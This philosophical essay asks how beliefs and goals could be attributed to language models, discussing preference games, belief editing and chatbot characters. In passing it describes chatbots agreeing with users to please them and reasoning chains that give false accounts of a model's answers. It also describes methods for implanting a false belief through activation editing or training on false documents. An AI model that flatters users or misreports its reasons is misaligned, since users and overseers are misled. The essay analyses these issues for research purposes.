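Chalmers says that a pure language model acts mainly by producing utterances. The choice of a single token seems too small to count as an action. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its reply, "The" 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.1. If it always continues "The" with "capital is Canberra", it will name Canberra in 90 per cent of its replies. So 0.5 isn't its degree of belief that Canberra is the capital, and a complete reply is a better unit to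 interpret than a single token. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that people converse for reasons. For example, they ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. An interpretivist looks for beliefs and desires that would make a model's replies reasonable in the same way.

At least three goals could rationalize a chatbot's replies, and they often lead to the same reply.

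| Input | If the goal is to continue the text plausibly | If the goal is to please the user | If the goal is to help the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about Australia's capital | "Canberra" | "Canberra" | "Canberra" |
| A user insists that it is Sydney | Whatever usually follows such a message | Agree | Disagree |
| Half of a muddled essay, with no request | More muddled essay | Praise the essay | Point out the muddle |

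The second row shows why an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. If the model agrees that the capital is Sydney, it may believe this and want to be truthful, or it may believe that the capital is Canberra and want to please the user. Asking the same question without the user's opinion would help decide between these interpretations.

Next-word training doesn't settle the matter in favour of the first goal. Natural selection favoured human desires because they led to surviving children, but a person who wants a biscuit doesn't usually want it in order to have children. But chatbots' behaviour outside conversations gives the first goal some support. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, cite early evidence that when their input isn't a dialogue between a user and an assistant, chatbots behave much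 like models trained only to predict text.

If a model's replies fit a desire to please and a desire to help equally well, Lewis's principle of charity would favour the desire to help, because that is the better desire by our standards. Relying on charity is risky if the purpose of interpretation is to discover whether a system has dangerous goals, as it partly is for Chalmers. An investigator should instead create situations in which the two desires would lead to different replies.

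*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' words have meaning, but that chatbots have the wrong goals and decision-making architecture for communicative intentions. The paper describes chatbots as using a reward model to plan approximately optimal choices. But developers typically use the reward model during training, and a finished chatbot can reply without it. The architecture is also irrelevant on the version of interpretivism that Lederman and Mahowald describe, where all that matters is whether intentions explain the behaviour well.

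### Do a model's choices fit any goal?

Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests goals but isn't decisive.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from games in which a player divides money with someone else. Most models favoured equal splits, and the researchers measured this preference with a standard formula for dislike of inequality. In a simple case, a player divides ten dollars and loses β units of satisfaction for every dollar she gets more than the other player. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β to her and an equal split is worth 5, so she prefers the equal split if β is greater than 0.5. By this kind of measure, the models disliked inequality more than people in experiments typically do.

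But the models moved towards taking more for themselves when the prompt hid the social context. Their preferences may be unstable, or the new wording may have changed what they believed about the game. Someone who hates inequality has no reason to share if she doesn't realize that there is another person. An interpreter therefore has to work out what the model believes about its situation before drawing conclusions about what it wants.

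The 2025 version of *What Do LLMs Want?* also describes a task in which a job-seeker receives one offer at a time and must accept it or keep looking. It reports that the models' choices weren't always rationalizable and sometimes suggested inconsistent preferences. For example, if a model accepted a wage of 50 and rejected 60 in otherwise identical circumstances, no ordinary preference for higher pay would fit both choices. Such inconsistency is more direct evidence against stable goals than the effect of wording on the division games.

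The case for attributing beliefs may be stronger. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gave a model many prompts about many cases and fitted a statistical model in which a hidden variable represents belief. It concludes that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in settings like those it tested. When a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, Chalmers suggests treating this like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person lacks a definite belief but has something like one in certain contexts.

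### Implanting a belief

Changing a belief gives a further test, because a new belief should affect more than the sentence that states it. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, researchers first had to find where it stored the tower's location. They let the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", then disrupted its activations for the tower's name so that it no longer answered "Paris". Next, they restored the original activations one part at a time to see which parts brought "Paris" back. Apart from the activations just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer had the largest effect, so the researchers edited the model there.

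The edited model advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. An interpretivist would hope for this result, because the change affected practical advice as well as statements about the tower. But Chalmers considers the representation fragile, partly because the edit worked in only one direction. Such methods also treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that they change how a model handles words more than what it believes.

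Further training on many documents written as if the false claim were true could implant it more thoroughly. An interpretivist would then ask the model questions whose answers depend indirectly on the claim, such as how long it takes to walk from the Colosseum to the tower, or how many tourists Paris would lose if its most famous monument were elsewhere. She would also check whether the model kept to the claim when challenged. A model that repeated the claim but still planned visits to Paris around the tower would have learned a sentence without acquiring the belief.

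### Stated reasons

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These chains may be poor thought logs, even though they are already in sentences. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues suggesting that they are often false accounts of why a model answered as it did. They also probably leave out important attitudes.

Suppose the correct answer was option A in every quiz example a model has seen. The model answers a new geography question with A and gives a sensible argument for it, but it would have chosen A whatever the question. An interpreter who attributes whatever beliefs make the model most reasonable is especially likely to be misled, because choosing A on the basis of the argument is more reasonable than choosing it because the earlier answers were A. The interpreter could find the mistake by moving the correct answer to option B, since the model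 would still choose A.

A step in a model's written reasoning can be a cause of its answer, because the model processes that step as part of its input. An investigator can test this by changing the step and seeing whether the conclusion changes too. If it does, the step plays part of the role of a judgement, even if the model's account of how it reached that step is false. If the conclusion stays the same, the text is better evidence of what the model tends to say than of what it believes.

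### The network, the conversation or the character?

The same network can give investment advice in one conversation and play a pirate in another, so an interpreter has to decide whose attitudes she is looking for. Congdon reports that Chalmers considers four candidates: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model spread over many machines, and a "thread", the sequence of processing that makes up one conversation. Chalmers prefers a virtual entity tied to the conversation and its memory.

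The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that users of a language model are under an illusion that they are talking to one lasting partner. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a written record connecting them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's answer that an online shopping cart also runs on many machines around the world, yet a customer has one cart. The example shows that something can persist across machines, but it doesn't show that such a thing has beliefs.

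Keeling and Street argue that the *character* has the beliefs. They begin with two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's behaviour from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it at least as well from Roberta's desire to play the queen convincingly. Roberta's desire also explains what happens when she steps out of the role. We can explain the game better with just the two players' minds than with four minds, so the queen has no mind of her own.

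Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot's character is like the queen, because they find no counterpart to Roberta, since the network's behaviour outside dialogues doesn't make sense as that of an agent with goals. They also deny that the user invents the character in the way the castaway in the film *Cast Away* invents a personality for his volleyball. If two people separately tried to predict a chatbot's opinions, its replies could show both of them that they were wrong, but nothing could correct their predictions about the volleyball. Keeling and Street conclude that, if interpretivism is true, the character plausibly has a mind. The character can change gradually during a conversation and remain the same character, but a prompt that suddenly transforms it may replace it with another. They also allow that a crude instruction to talk like a pirate may produce a character with too little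 psychology to require a mind.

This is a good argument for attributing *goals* to characters, but a weaker one for attributing beliefs. The investment adviser and the pirate will both say that Paris is in France, and will both make the same mistake if the training text contained one. An interpretation that gives each character separate beliefs doesn't explain why they agree. It also doesn't account well for a character who believes that the Earth is flat, because the network must use accurate information about the Earth to work out what such a person would get wrong. It may be better to say that the network stores information which characters draw on selectively, and that a character's beliefs are the part of this information that guides its replies.

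### Perceiving only text

On Williams's account, perceptions and intentions must have content before interpretation can begin. He explains even a thermostat's content by what its parts do for the whole system, so training could give a language model similar functions even though it has no evolved senses. Its input states would have the function of responding to particular tokens, and its output states the function of producing them. The model would then "perceive" that a certain word has occurred and "intend" to write another.

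Everything except text would then lie outside the model's bubble, as the distant forest lies outside Sally's. Williams could solve both cases the same way. The existence of cities, rivers and people explains a vast body of consistent writing much better than any theory about words alone, so a reasonable interpretation would give the model beliefs about such things. His preference for natural properties would also help rule out the reinterpretation of TEXAS as California, which preserved every truth only by making LARGER stand for a twisted relation that explains little. A text-only model could have beliefs about the world more easily on Williams's theory than on Chalmers's, which requires basic concepts that already refer to the world.

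But it is unclear what evidence the model has. If training is like a lifetime of reading, the model's evidence includes an enormous amount of testimony, much of which it can reasonably believe. If training is more like evolution, the model's evidence is only the current conversation, and its belief that Paris is in France is closer to an instinct than to a conclusion. We can't use standards of human rationality to decide which comparison is right, because no human mind formed in this way. Williams says that to make predictions about an alien psychology, we would need either an account of its structure and of what is rational for it, or a completely general theory of rationality, and that neither is available yet.
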